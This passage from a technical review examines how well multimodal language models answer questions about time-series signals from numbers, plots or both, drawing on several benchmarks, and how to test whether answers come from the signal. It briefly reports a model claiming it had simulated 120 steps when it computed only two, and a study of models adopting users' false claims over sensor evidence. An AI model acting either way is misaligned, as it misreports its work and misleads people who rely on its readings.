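Adding a few labelled examples raised the whale score to 91 percent, compared with 82 percent for the best of eight trained models. On activities recorded with a phone, the few-shot score was 67 percent, compared with 12.5 percent from digits, 17 percent for guessing and 90 percent for the best trained model. Liu and colleagues report that VL-Time beat all eight trained models on four of the six tasks, but its win on the ECG task is weak evidence because the trained models had learned almost nothing. They scored between 22 and 26 percent, where guessing gets 25 percent, while GPT-4o reached 44 percent. Several of the percentages also suggest very small test sets (91.67 percent on one task would be 11 out of 12). Since the VL-Time prompts included clues as well as plots, we can't credit the images with all of the gains over digits.

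### When features in text do as well

The main comparisons so far used models from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Visual Prompts with Eye-Tracking Data for MLLM-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) used GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, to work out what people were doing at a screen from their eye movements. It compared three kinds of image. A timeline plots horizontal and vertical gaze position over time, a heatmap colours the parts of the screen where people looked longest, and a scanpath traces the route of their gaze. Each kind was drawn in two versions, one from the raw positions and one from extracted fixations (moments when the gaze rests) and saccades (the jumps between them).

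There were also two text formats, one listing raw coordinates and the other listing fixations and saccades with their positions and durations. The table gives accuracy for ten-second windows with one example per class. The first dataset covers controlled laboratory tasks, such as reading or following a jumping dot, and the other two cover ordinary computer use, such as browsing, searching and writing.

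| Dataset | Guessing | Raw coordinates | Features as text | Average of six plots | Best plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GazeBase | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| SedentaryActivity | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| DesktopActivity | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Every plot beat the raw coordinates here, although the GazeBase coordinates included only one in ten samples so that they would fit in the prompt. Without examples, plots of the raw data still did better in six of nine comparisons. But features written as text did about as well as plots. The score of the best of six plots overstates how well plots would do on a new dataset, because the user would not know in advance which one to choose. The text features scored slightly higher than the average plot on two datasets and slightly lower on the third. With 180 to 240 test cases per dataset, differences of a few points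 could be chance.

Plots may therefore have beaten digits in the earlier results mainly because raw digits are a poor format, rather than because images suit signals especially well. If reliable software exists for extracting the relevant features, a short list of them is a serious alternative to a plot. But the list took about twice as many tokens as the images here, and a plot is more attractive when nobody knows which features matter.

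The low scores on ordinary computer use are partly due to the short windows. In SedentaryActivity, lengthening the window from 10 to 60 seconds raised accuracy with heatmaps from about 0.3 to above 0.5, where it levelled off. Accuracy with timelines peaked at 0.45 with 70 seconds and fell to 0.39 at 100 seconds, which the study attributes to overcrowding. Heatmaps don't have that problem, since a longer recording adds colour to the same map. The best accuracy with text was 0.43. In DesktopActivity, accuracy stayed near 0.3 for every window length and format.

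The best type of image also depended on the activity. With 100-second windows, GPT-5.1 recognised game playing in 21 of 30 cases from heatmaps and in 9 from scanpaths. It recognised reading in 19 cases from heatmaps and in 26 from scanpaths, which preserve the order in which the eyes move along the lines.

### Resolution, axes, panels and labels

Researchers have tested several drawing choices by changing only the picture. Most cosmetic choices matter little, as long as the relevant part of the signal is large enough to see.

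**Resolution.** Daswani and colleagues redrew their function plots at 25 to 400 dots per inch. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average accuracy stayed between 0.67 and 0.72, even though the coarsest plots were only about 160 by 120 pixels. Resolution mattered more for ECGs. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on exam questions about heart recordings was 0.31 at 25 dots per inch, 0.42 at 50 and 0.44 at 100. The open model Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.39 to 0.44. This is probably because the small waves of a heartbeat may vanish in a tiny image, while a parabola stays recognizable. *Revitalizing Medical Time Series with Vision-Informed Retrieval* (2026), which used an image encoder on medical signals, found that performance fell sharply at 5 dots per inch and was stable from 50 to 200. It recommends lines of moderate width.

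**Colour and style.** The same medical study found that colouring the channels made almost no difference. Daswani and colleagues found that changing the colours, marker shapes or plotting style moved Gemini's accuracy by only a few points, whereas noise in the data lowered it from about 95 percent to 40 percent.

**Axis range.** An automatically set range can hide small features. If an ECG plot is 448 pixels high and covers 2 millivolts, a bump of 0.1 millivolts is about 22 pixels high. If a loose electrode causes a spike of 20 millivolts and the axis stretches to include it, the bump shrinks to about 2 pixels. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) varied the image resolution, the stretch of time shown and the vertical range for a model trained to find anomalies in plots, while keeping the model, prompt and data fixed. Moderate changes did little harm, but some choices affected performance substantially.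 Performance depended more on how clearly the anomaly stood out than on the resolution of the whole image. When the size of a movement matters, the labelled examples and the new window should share one fixed range, because otherwise a gentle movement and a violent one may look alike.

Yoon and colleagues drew the three axes of an accelerometer either as coloured lines in one plot or in three separate panels. Average accuracy on three tasks was 0.61 with one plot and 0.51 with panels, perhaps because panels make it harder to compare the axes at the same moment. Daswani and colleagues found a small benefit from separating the accelerometer from the gyroscope, which measures rotation, while keeping the three axes of each together. Both results fit a rule of overlaying channels that share a unit and splitting those that don't. The rule doesn't work for brain recordings because they can have 256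 channels.

**Labels.** Removing the legend or the time stamps lowered VL-Time's accuracy on both tasks Liu and colleagues checked. Removing the legend did the most harm on phone movements, where the model needs to know which line is which axis. Labels matter less for naming the shape of a curve, and Gemini lost only 3 to 5 points when Daswani and colleagues removed most or all of them. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe time series, found that models reported the maximum, minimum and mean more accurately when the numbers were written on the plot. It also found that models' attention fell mostly on titles and axis labels, with little on the line itself. A title should therefore name the measurement and leave out any suspected answer, such as "possible fall".

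**Window length.** The window has to be long enough to contain the behaviour and short enough for its fastest important feature to cover several columns of pixels. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, the main spike of a heartbeat covers about ten columns in a ten-second window but fewer than two in a one-minute window. For a longer recording, you can plot an overview and add close-ups of the stretches that matter. Each image adds a few hundred tokens.

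## How well current models answer questions from numbers, plots or both

In 2024, language models did little better than guessing on an early broad test of reasoning about time series. To build the test, Merrill and colleagues had GPT-4 generate descriptions of made-up situations that change over time, such as an employee's productivity over a year. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a caption and a short program that generated a matching series. This produced about 8,700 pairs of captions and series.

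In one test, models were given only the values of a series and had to choose which of four captions described where it came from, so random guessing would score 25 percent. LLaMA-13B scored 28 percent, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored 33.5 percent. Giving GPT-4 a plot instead of digits barely changed its score. Ten people with data science experience scored 66 percent using a line graph without axis labels.

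Another test used "what if" questions, such as whether a coffee shop's peak sales would change if half as many customers came at noon. Models got 78 to 92 percent of these right without seeing the series, so Merrill and colleagues replaced the questions with ones that compared two series. GPT-4 scored 53 percent with the series and 51 percent without them. It had written the questions, so it may have identified correct answers by their style. For 144 of the questions, the researchers made a wrong option by changing the numbers in the correct answer. GPT-4's score fell to 28 percent, which can't be distinguished from guessing on so few questions, while people scored 62 percent.

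Later benchmarks tested much stronger models, and some asked a model the same questions with the data given as numbers, as plots and as both.

### Fifteen tasks, three kinds of input

The 4,125 questions in TSRBench are all multiple-choice and come from 14 fields. Yu and colleagues sorted them into 15 tasks in four groups: perception, reasoning, prediction and decision-making. The perception questions use artificial series. Many of the others use real records, including river levels, basketball games, share prices, weather and ECGs. More than half of the questions involve several series.

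Text models received the series as digits. Vision models received line plots with grid lines, and each series had its own panel above a shared time axis. Three OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) took the whole test three times, with digits, plots and both. GPT-5 had the highest overall scores, in percent:

| Task | Guessing (estimate) | Numbers | Plots | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perception* | | | | |
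| Recognising patterns | 33 | 75.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Judging noise | 33 | 62.1 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Identifying anomalies | 33 | 61.2 | 69.8 | 61.2 |
| Comparing series | 50 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 70.8 |
| *Reasoning* | | | | |
| What produced the series | 17 | 42.3 | 34.6 | 38.9 |
| Which series affects which | 25 | 55.3 | 37.0 | 50.3 |
| Missing event | 25 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| Order of events | 25 | 68.8 | 68.1 | 68.8 |
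| Numerical reasoning | 25 | 72.2 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Applying given rules | 25 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 44.0 |
| Inferring a rule | 25 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| *Prediction* | | | | |
| Forecasting values | 25 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| Predicting an event | 50 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| *Decisions* | | | | |
| Treatment from an ECG | 25 | 31.9 | 26.9 | 31.9 |
| Best trading strategy | 20 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 |
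| **All questions** | 29 | 55.5 | 52.4 | 55.6 |

The guessing column is an estimate based on the example question that Yu and colleagues published for each task. Those examples have two to six options, and if they are typical, guessing would average about 29 percent over the 15 tasks. The weakest models in the study scored about 31 percent, which is consistent with this estimate.

The 50 percent expected from random guessing is probably too low a baseline for event prediction, where a typical question is whether it will rain in New York in the next 24 hours. Four vision models scored only 24 to 26 percent on this task, probably because about three quarters of the questions have the same answer and those models kept choosing the other one. If so, a program that always gave the common answer would score about 76 percent, and GPT-5's 79.7 percent would be only slightly better.

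Plots gave higher scores than numbers on all four perception tasks, by 5 to 10 points, while numbers gave higher scores on ten of the other eleven tasks. The largest gap, 18 points in favor of numbers, was in working out which series affects which. The example for that task gives daily water levels from five river sensors, so the answer may depend on which sensor changes first. A delay of a day or two is easier to find in a list of values than across five stacked panels.

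Some of the low scores have more to do with the questions than with how well the model reads the signal. In one example, the model gets half a second of acceleration, ten samples per axis, and must choose among six activities that include walking, going upstairs and going downstairs. Half a second covers about one step, so even a perfect reader might often be wrong. In the example for applying given rules, the model gets the equations of a chaotic system and must choose which of four series matches them exactly for 120 steps. A short program could answer this, but a model that does the arithmetic in words has to get hundreds of calculations right.

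### Different questions solved, but little gain from both

Giving the three models both numbers and plots raised their scores by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points over the better single input. GPT-5 scored almost the same with numbers as with both. The scores for o4-mini were 47.7 percent with numbers, 46.6 with plots and 48.2 with both. For GPT-5-mini they were 46.6, 46.0 and 46.9.

One possible explanation is that a model solves the same questions from numbers as from plots. Yu and colleagues tested this by counting the questions each model solved both from numbers alone and from plots alone (the intersection) and those it solved from at least one of the two (the union). Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 questions right from numbers and 52 from plots. If those 52 are all among the 55, the union is 55 and the plots add nothing. If only 30 questions are right both ways, the union is 55 + 52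 − 30 = 77, which is the score the model would get by always choosing the right format for each question.

The models solved few questions in both the numbers-only and plots-only settings, but many in at least one, so the two formats helped with different questions. When given both formats together, the models mostly solved questions they had already solved with one of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that numbers and plots are strongly complementary, and that current models fail to combine them.

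That conclusion may be too strong, because guessing also produces a gap between union and intersection. A model that knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 60 from four options each would get about 55 right. If it took the test again in the same format, with new guesses, about 44 answers would be right both times and about 66 at least once. A union of 66 could therefore occur without any complementarity between numbers and plots. Comparing the union of numbers and plots with the union of two runs on numbers alone would show how much the format contributes.

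The differences between tasks are better evidence that the format matters, since guessing alone is unlikely to produce an 18-point gap on a large set of questions. They also suggest using plots for questions about shape and numbers for everything else. This rule would average 61.1 percent on GPT-5's scores, with every task counted equally, compared with 59.0 for numbers, 57.1 for plots and 59.8 for both. The rule gains only about two points over numbers alone, even though it has the unfair advantage of being derived from the same scores. Most of the union's gain therefore comes from differences between individual questions that nobody yet knows how to predict.

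Adding a second input can also lower accuracy. GPT-5 identified anomalies correctly 69.8 percent of the time from plots alone, but only 61.2 percent of the time from plots and digits together. GPT-5-mini dropped from 69.0 to 63.6 percent. Each model scored the same with both inputs as with digits alone, so both seem to have relied on the digits, the less useful input.

### Resolution, effort and ready-made statistics

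Yu and colleagues redrew the plots at 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 pixels per inch and got the best results at 100. They suggest that very high-resolution images make it harder for a model to focus on the overall pattern. Low resolution hurt performance less when the model also received the numbers, which is one reason to include both.

Reasoning effort mattered much more than the choice of input. With both inputs, the high-effort setting raised o4-mini's score from 48.2 to 52.5 percent and GPT-5-mini's from 46.9 to 54.1 percent, which put GPT-5-mini almost level with the larger GPT-5 on low effort. The scores in the table come from GPT-5's low-effort setting and would probably have been higher with more effort.

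The gains were concentrated in a few tasks. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 36 to 69 percent at working out which series affects which, and from 33 to 56 percent at ordering events. Pattern recognition improved by only 2 points. Both models' scores for choosing a trading strategy fell to 24 percent, close to guessing. Yu and colleagues separately tested GPT-5 and two open models with reasoning turned off. Perception scores barely fell, but scores in the other three groups dropped sharply. Someone who only wants to know whether a signal is rising or repeating can therefore use a fast setting, but reasoning is worth the extra time and cost for questions that require several steps.

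In the same study, adding a page of statistics to each prompt raised overall accuracy by 1.2 points for o4-mini, 0.5 for GPT-5-mini and 0.6 for GPT-5. A program calculated the average, the spread and the slope of a fitted straight line, listed peaks and valleys that stood out by at least half a standard deviation, and marked sudden jumps. When there were several series, it also gave their correlations and the delay at which each pair matched best.

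That is a small improvement compared with the eye-tracking study, where features written as text did about as well as plots. The eye-tracking features were chosen for that kind of signal, whereas the same statistics were used here for heartbeats and share prices. The models also already had the full series in two formats. The one large gain, GPT-5's 14-point improvement at applying given rules, is hard to explain because the example question requires an exact simulation, and averages and peaks should do little to help with that. The other two models barely changed on that task.

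### What the wrong answers had in common

Yu and colleagues sampled ten failures per task from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each given both numbers and plots. They sorted the failures into errors of perception, reasoning, domain knowledge and understanding of the question. In all three models, most were errors of perception or reasoning.

One of the reasoning errors came from the chaotic system. The model calculated only the first two of 120 steps and made a small error in the second. It then wrote that it had simulated the rest, and it chose the wrong series with nothing in its answer to support the choice.

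In one example classed as a perception error, the model had to choose which of five trading strategies would have best limited losses over a given price history. It described the prices as fairly steady and chose a strategy that follows trends, but the right answer was one that buys after sharp falls and sells after sharp rises. The published analysis attributes the error to misreading the series, but its account of the series' true shape is based largely on the correct answer. The model may instead have misjudged how the strategies behave. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the price swings and comparing them with the model's description. The sample also includes ten failures from every task, regardless of how many each task had, so it can't show which kind of error is most common across the whole benchmark.

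### A benchmark where both inputs helped

Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *MMTS-Bench*, report that combining numbers and plots substantially improves performance. Their 2,424 questions come in four sets:

- Base has 700 questions about artificial series.
- InWild has 1,084 questions about real records from transport, cloud computing, climate, economics and healthcare.
- Match has 400 questions that ask which of four series is most similar to a given one.
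- Align has 240 questions that match series with descriptions.

They compared inputs on the most models in InWild. It mixes two-option questions with longer multiple-choice ones, so guessing gets 37.5 percent. Human experts scored 67 percent. These are the models' scores, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Numbers | Plots | Both | Gain over the better input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 72 | 76 | +4 |
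| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 69 | 73 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71 | 67 | 71 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 58 | 63 | +5 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 59 | 63 | +1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59 | 49 | 58 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37 | 36 | 39 | +2 |

The average gain is about 2 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so only the gains of 4 and 5 points look convincing. The gain over numbers alone seems larger, at 8 points for Gemini. On TSRBench, the average gain over the better input was 0.3 points, so results on the two benchmarks differ less than their summaries suggest.

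Part of the remaining difference may come from the choice of models. No model was tested on both benchmarks with all three inputs. The three models tested with all three inputs on TSRBench were OpenAI reasoning models, and Yin and colleagues tested GPT-5 only with numbers. Their results vary even among one company's models, from a 5-point gain for GPT-4.1 to a 1-point loss for its smaller version.

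The InWild questions may also favour giving models both inputs because of how they were written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them from the plot, the raw values and a set of calculated statistics, and human experts then reviewed them. Questions written with both the plot and the values available are likely to need both. (Claude's own scores deserve less weight because it wrote the questions, and Yin and colleagues left it out of their ranking.) By contrast, many TSRBench questions come from older datasets and depend on arithmetic or background text, which a plot does little to clarify.

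The benefit of giving a model both numbers and plots also depends on the kind of answer required. Some Base questions require a number, such as the length of a cycle, and an answer within 10 percent counts as correct. GPT-4o scored 41 percent on these with numbers, 28 with plots and 51 with both. On questions about trends, the scores were 6, 17 and 42 percent, and on questions about repeating cycles they were 9, 10 and 37. GPT-4o apparently used the plot to find the pattern and the digits to measure it. TSRBench scores may well not show this benefit, because the questions are all multiple-choice and a rough reading is often enough to answer them. On the multiple-choice part of Base, GPT-4o scored 55 percent with plots and 51 with both, which fits that explanation.

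This is the best evidence for supplying both inputs, but it comes from one model. On the same numerical questions, the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25 percent with plots alone but 19 percent with both. Anyone who needs measurements from a plotted signal should try both inputs on a few series with known answers before relying on them together.

Yin and colleagues also found that reasoning effort greatly affected scores. Given only numbers, GPT-5 scored 56 percent on InWild with minimal effort and 72 percent with high effort. In one part of Match, the model has to find the closest series after one has been reversed in time. GPT-5 scored 26 percent on this part with minimal effort, about the same as guessing, and 86 percent with high effort.

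Only some models fit another of their conclusions, that models are weaker on questions about one stretch of a series than on questions about the whole. GPT-4o fit it on the numerical questions, scoring 13 percent for a stretch and 43 percent for the whole when it read digits. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher for a stretch (71 percent) than for the whole (60 percent). Cutting the series to the relevant part first may therefore matter less with a strong model.

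Gemini scored 76 percent on InWild, 9 points above the human experts, whereas in 2024 GPT-4 scored more than 30 points below the people in the study by Merrill's group. The two tests used different questions, so the change doesn't measure progress exactly. The experts' 67 percent also shows that InWild's official answers are debatable. A model may outscore the experts partly because its reasoning resembles that of the model used to write the questions.

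### Exams generated from real recordings

Average scores on a large benchmark are a poor guide to how a model will do on one particular kind of sensor. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* generates a test from the user's own data. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4 by default, writes small Python programs that each select part of a recording, create a question about it and calculate the correct answer. The system then runs each program to check that it works, has another model judge the question, and gives sample questions to models of different strengths. An accepted program costs about 9 cents and can produce many questions.

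The researchers used this method to make 857 questions from two ECG collections, a set of hospital waveforms, share prices and weather records. The models mainly saw plots, and guessing would get 25 percent. The table shows accuracy for the best two models and for the older GPT-4o, with the average taken over the five datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
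| MIT-BIH (ECG) | 197 | 42 | 53 | 61 |
| PTB-XL (ECG) | 151 | 42 | 45 | 46 |
| Hospital waveforms | 205 | 39 | 42 | 40 |
| Share prices | 209 | 59 | 62 | 62 |
| Weather | 95 | 39 | 55 | 45 |
| Average | | 44 | 52 | 51 |

Each dataset has 95 to 209 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of 7 to 10 points, so most of the differences between GPT-5 and Gemini could be due to chance. The open model Gemma 3 27B scored higher than both on PTB-XL, at 52 percent, but that lead could also be due to chance.

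These scores are much lower than GPT-5's results on perception in TSRBench, although the models read plots in both cases. TSRBench took its perception questions from TimeSeriesExam, an earlier set by the same group that uses artificial series and more than 100 hand-written templates. Those questions cover general properties such as trends, cycles and noise. The exams built from real recordings also require knowledge of hearts or markets, and often several steps of reasoning.

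The selection of questions probably also lowers the scores. The system discards a program if weaker models do better on its questions than stronger ones. It keeps a program if every model does badly, because the questions may be difficult, but they may also be badly worded or have a wrong answer key. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* reports that clinicians' comments on the instructions made the medical exams more valid. Anyone who generates an exam for a new sensor should at least check by hand the questions that every model gets wrong.

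All three benchmarks tested general models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. In October 2026, Zisling and colleagues still compared their own model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on signals, with GPT-5 on TSRBench. Their model scored 53.2 percent and GPT-5 scored 55.6 percent. The benchmark results therefore show what general models could do in 2025, mostly by prompting alone, and do not establish the limit for models of late 2026.

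### Forecasting follows different rules

Larger models did better on most of TSRBench, but not on prediction. Yu and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger model always does better, 0 if size makes no difference and negative if larger models tend to do worse. For text models, the correlation was 0.89 for perception, 0.98 for reasoning and −0.24 for prediction, and for vision models it was 0.83, 0.64 and −0.26. On the forecasting questions, the small Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51 percent, while GPT-5 scored at most 39 percent.

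Yu and colleagues link this result to doubts that Tan and colleagues raised in 2024 about whether language models are useful for forecasting. The questions may be part of the reason. The published example describes a report on producer prices and asks which of four lists gives the next 35 values of the Dow Jones share index. Nobody can forecast share prices well over such a stretch, so a larger model has little advantage. Some of the wrong options are also just the true future values with a simple change, such as reversed order, and a model might choose between the options without forecasting. However, Yu and colleagues checked the format by having models write out the values instead, and found a similar relationship with model size.

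Language models can read a description of the situation behind a time series, which ordinary forecasting programs can't, but in a 2024 test such descriptions hardly helped GPT-4. Merrill and colleagues gave it the first 80 percent of each of 2,000 time series and asked it to forecast the rest, with and without a description that sometimes revealed what would happen. The description improved 1,040 of the forecasts, or 52 percent, and made the others worse. Even with it, GPT-4 did not clearly beat a program that repeated the median of the earlier values.

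Later results depend heavily on the data. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received each series with a text, and TimesFM-2.5, a forecasting-only model that received the series alone. Gemini was far ahead on an older benchmark with texts written for the test, and letting it write code to adjust TimesFM's forecasts worked even better. On a new collection of 190 real series, with real news and other background, TimesFM was slightly ahead of Gemini, and the code adjustments made its forecasts worse. The texts written for the older benchmark were so specific that using them was almost like following an instruction, while real news rarely contains such direct information about what a series will do next.

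Better background information can still help. When Liu and colleagues replaced the event descriptions in another benchmark with more detailed ones, and kept the series, model and prompt the same, Gemini's error fell by 7 percent.

Memory is a further problem, because a language model may have read about the period it is supposed to forecast. Liu and colleagues checked this on 120 series of internet search activity by comparing periods before and after June 2024, when the training data of two language models ended. The scores are forecasting errors scaled so that series of different sizes can be compared, and lower is better:

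| Model | Before June 2024 | After June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The errors of TimesFM and Moirai, forecasting models whose training data did not include these series, rose by less than 2 percent, which suggests the later period was only slightly harder to forecast. The errors of the two language models rose by 12 to 16 percent. Gemini was more accurate than TimesFM in the earlier period but less accurate in the later one, so testing only on old data would have led to choosing the wrong model for future forecasts.

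## Testing whether the answer comes from the signal or from the words

A model can answer a question about a signal correctly without using the signal. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues found that models answered at least 78 percent of their "what if" questions correctly without the time series. The wording of a prompt usually makes some answers more likely than others even without any measurements, and this bias is called the text prior. An answer is grounded if changing the relevant part of the signal would change it. Accuracy doesn't distinguish grounded answers from correct answers that come from the text prior, so telling them apart takes further tests.

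### How words give answers away

A model can narrow the choice using only the names of the options. If a question about a recording from a watch offers sitting, walking, juggling and fencing, a model that ignores the signal can still rule out the last two because few people do them.

Task descriptions also contain hints. For example, "Find the falls in these recordings" implies that there are falls. The task description often misled GPT-4o when the model chose among kinds of plot, so Yoon and colleagues told it to disregard prior knowledge about sensors. In the final prompts, they also gave every plot to be classified the same neutral title, "target data". An instruction like theirs is worth adding, but it is not evidence that a particular answer came from the plot.

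Metadata can also hint at the answer. A recording made at three in the morning is probably of sleep, and a patient's age makes some heart diagnoses more likely. A user's remark, such as "I think I was cycling", may contain the answer.

The test questions, or the data behind them, may also have been in the model's training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. Many sensor studies reuse the same public datasets, whose files, labels and descriptions are online. A model might have learned which label belongs to a recording or, less directly, which classes a dataset contains and how common each one is. Liu and colleagues found signs of such memorization in forecasting, where two language models did worse on periods after their training data ended. Contamination is harder to check for with labelled recordings, because companies rarely publish what their models were trained on.

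### Four tests

The tests need questions with known answers, preferably a few hundred. The tester runs the questions unchanged, then changes one thing and runs them again, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the answer options.

| Change | What it isolates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the signal and keep the words | How far the words alone lead | Whether the model reads the right part of the signal when it has one |
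| Swap signals between questions | Whether answers follow the signal or stay with the words | Whether the model would detect a subtler difference |
| Replace class names with neutral codes | How much the names contribute | Whether a lower score means lost hints or lost knowledge |
| Add a false claim about the answer | How far a remark can move the answer | Whether the model deferred to the user or could not read the signal |

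Some models will refuse to answer when the signal is removed, so the prompt should ask for a best guess, and the tester should count refusals separately.

Swapping signals works best between questions with different correct answers. If a window of walking data replaces a window of sleeping data, and the prompt still gives the time as three in the morning, an answer based on the signal changes to walking. It is useful to count how many answers match the new signal, how many keep the old label and how many do neither. The total number of changed answers is not enough, because a model that guesses will also change its answers.

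If neutral codes such as K and R replace "walking" and "cycling", the model needs labelled examples to learn what each code means. The task then becomes partly one of matching windows to examples. A drop in the score is also ambiguous, because the name "walking" may lead the model to guess, but it also lets the model use the legitimate knowledge that walking is rhythmic.

Careful design can make some of this testing unnecessary. If every prompt has identical words, the words can't distinguish one question from another. With four equally common classes, a model that ignores the signal then gets 25 percent, whatever its prior. A score reliably above that must come from the signal, though a strong prior can still lower the score by pulling answers towards one class.

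None of the four tests detects a model that has memorised labelled recordings. Such a model does badly without the signal and changes its answer when the signal is swapped, so its answers seem to come from reading the signal. The best protection is to use unpublished recordings, or ones made after the model's training data ended. A weaker check is to start each window half a second later, which changes the string of digits but rarely changes the correct label.

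### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a model sorts 100 windows of watch data into sleeping, sitting, walking and cycling, 25 of each. Every prompt gives the time of day. The model gets 62 percent right with the signal and 48 percent when the signal is removed from the prompts. Guessing would get 25 percent.

The model scores 37 points above guessing, but it can get 23 of those points, for a score of 48 percent, from the words alone. The signal adds the other 14. The maker of a watch app may want the model to use the time of day, but that hint will mislead the model about someone who works nights.

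The two percentages don't show how many individual answers depended on the signal. The number of questions the model got right both times could be anywhere from 10 (62 + 48 − 100) to 48. If it is 48, the signal added 14 correct answers and made none wrong. If it is 10, the model got 52 questions right only with the signal and 38 right only without it. The 14-point gain has a margin of error of about 7 points in the first case and 18 in the second, so in the second case it could easily be chance. The tester therefore has to compare the two runs question by question.

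### When the user contradicts the sensor

Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, ran the false-claim test on four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. In each question, the sensor data supported one of four options and a remark from the user supported another. For instance, the data might indicate walking while the user claimed to be sitting.

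The test had 252 such conflicts from four datasets. Two datasets covered activities, with 144 cases between them. The researchers generated these from statistical distributions rather than from new recordings, and gave the model 14 summary features with names like "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". The 48 smart-home cases were logs of motion and door sensors, with room names. The 60 health cases were labelled readings next to the person's usual values, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a baseline of 65. The first letter that the model produced counted as its answer, so it could not reason first. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each source:

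| Model | Activity: sensor | Activity: user | Home: sensor | Home: user | Health: sensor | Health: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 55 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 90 | 10 | 83 | 5 | 12 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 100 | 8 | 92 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-35B | 0 | 99 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 52 | 10 |

Two figures in the paper need correcting. The 576 conflicts described as spanning four datasets are the 144 activity cases multiplied by four models. The paper also gives 88.8 to 100 percent as the range of activity cases in which the models' answers agreed with the user, but the lowest value in its results is 90.0 percent. The 88.8 is the difference between the share of answers that agreed with the user and the share that agreed with the sensor.

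Zhang, Qin and Chen call the pattern authority inversion, and argue that it depends on format because it disappears when the data are easy to interpret. The health results support this only for the two Qwen models. Llama and GLM mostly chose an option that neither source supported, and Llama picked the sensor's answer 5 percent of the time, far less often than guessing would. The datasets differ in subject as well as format. Rewriting the numbers as verbal descriptions raised Llama's accuracy from 4 to 15.5 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

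The proposed explanation is geometric. Just before a model answers, its last layer holds a vector, which has between 2,048 and 4,096 entries in these models. Each answer letter has its own direction in the same space, and the model chooses the letter whose direction fits the vector best. Adding sensor data to the prompt moves the vector, but only movement along the letters' directions can change the answer, and those directions span at most four dimensions. The researchers measured the share of useful movement with a ratio:

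CIR = (length of the movement along the answer directions) / (length of the whole movement)

The calculation excludes changes in the vector's length, which don't affect the choice. The ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 for activity features and 0.07 to 0.17 for users' remarks. A movement in a random direction would give a ratio of about √(4/4095) ≈ 0.03. By this measure, the numbers changed the model's internal state but hardly moved it towards any answer.

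That random level applies only to vectors with 4,096 entries. For the two Qwen models, whose vectors are shorter, the random level is about 0.04, and their ratios were 1.4 and 1.8 times that. GLM's ratio was more than twice its random level, and only Llama's was no higher than random. So some information from the numbers may have reached the answer in three of the models, though the ratio doesn't measure whether it favoured the right letter.

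Pushing the vector towards the correct letter and away from the user's letter fixed 80 percent of 802 wrong answers, while random pushes of the same size fixed none. This is good evidence that the letter directions control the answer, but it doesn't show that the model had read the sensor data, because the researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the direction of the push.

### Deference or inability to read

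A model that can't interpret the features has no sensor evidence to weigh against what the user says. Its accuracy with the sensor data alone is therefore crucial. *Authority Inversion* reports this only for Qwen3-4B and Llama, as a range of 28.6 to 40.5 percent over all four datasets. On 252 questions, 28.6 percent can't be distinguished from guessing. The 40.5 percent includes the home and health cases, which are easier to interpret. If a model with that overall score got 60 percent of those cases right, its accuracy on the activity questions would be 26 percent.

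The models may have been guessing the activity even before the user said anything. Following the user would then be sensible, since people usually know whether they are sitting. Zhang, Qin and Chen partly agree, and describe the failure as one in encoding numbers rather than in judging credibility. If that is right, "authority" is a misleading name for the problem, and reducing the user's influence won't solve it.

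The paper's remedy blends the model's internal state at selected layers with its state for a prompt that contains only the question and the options. Accuracy at recognizing activities rose from 0–1.6 percent to 21.9–27.5 percent, about what guessing would get with four options. The second prompt contains neither the sensor data nor the user's remark, so the blending probably suppressed the influence of both. When the model had only sensor data, with no conflicting remark, the remedy lowered accuracy to 23–29 percent.

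A better test of deference would add false claims only to questions that the model answers correctly from the signal alone. Some of those correct answers would still be lucky guesses. A model that scores 40 percent on four-option questions may get only 20 answers in 100 from the signal and another 20 by guessing on the other 80. Repeating each question with the options in different orders, and keeping only the questions answered correctly every time, would remove most of the lucky guesses. The share of the remaining answers that switch to the user's claim would measure deference. The study also tested no large commercial models, so they may not show the near-total agreement with users that it found.

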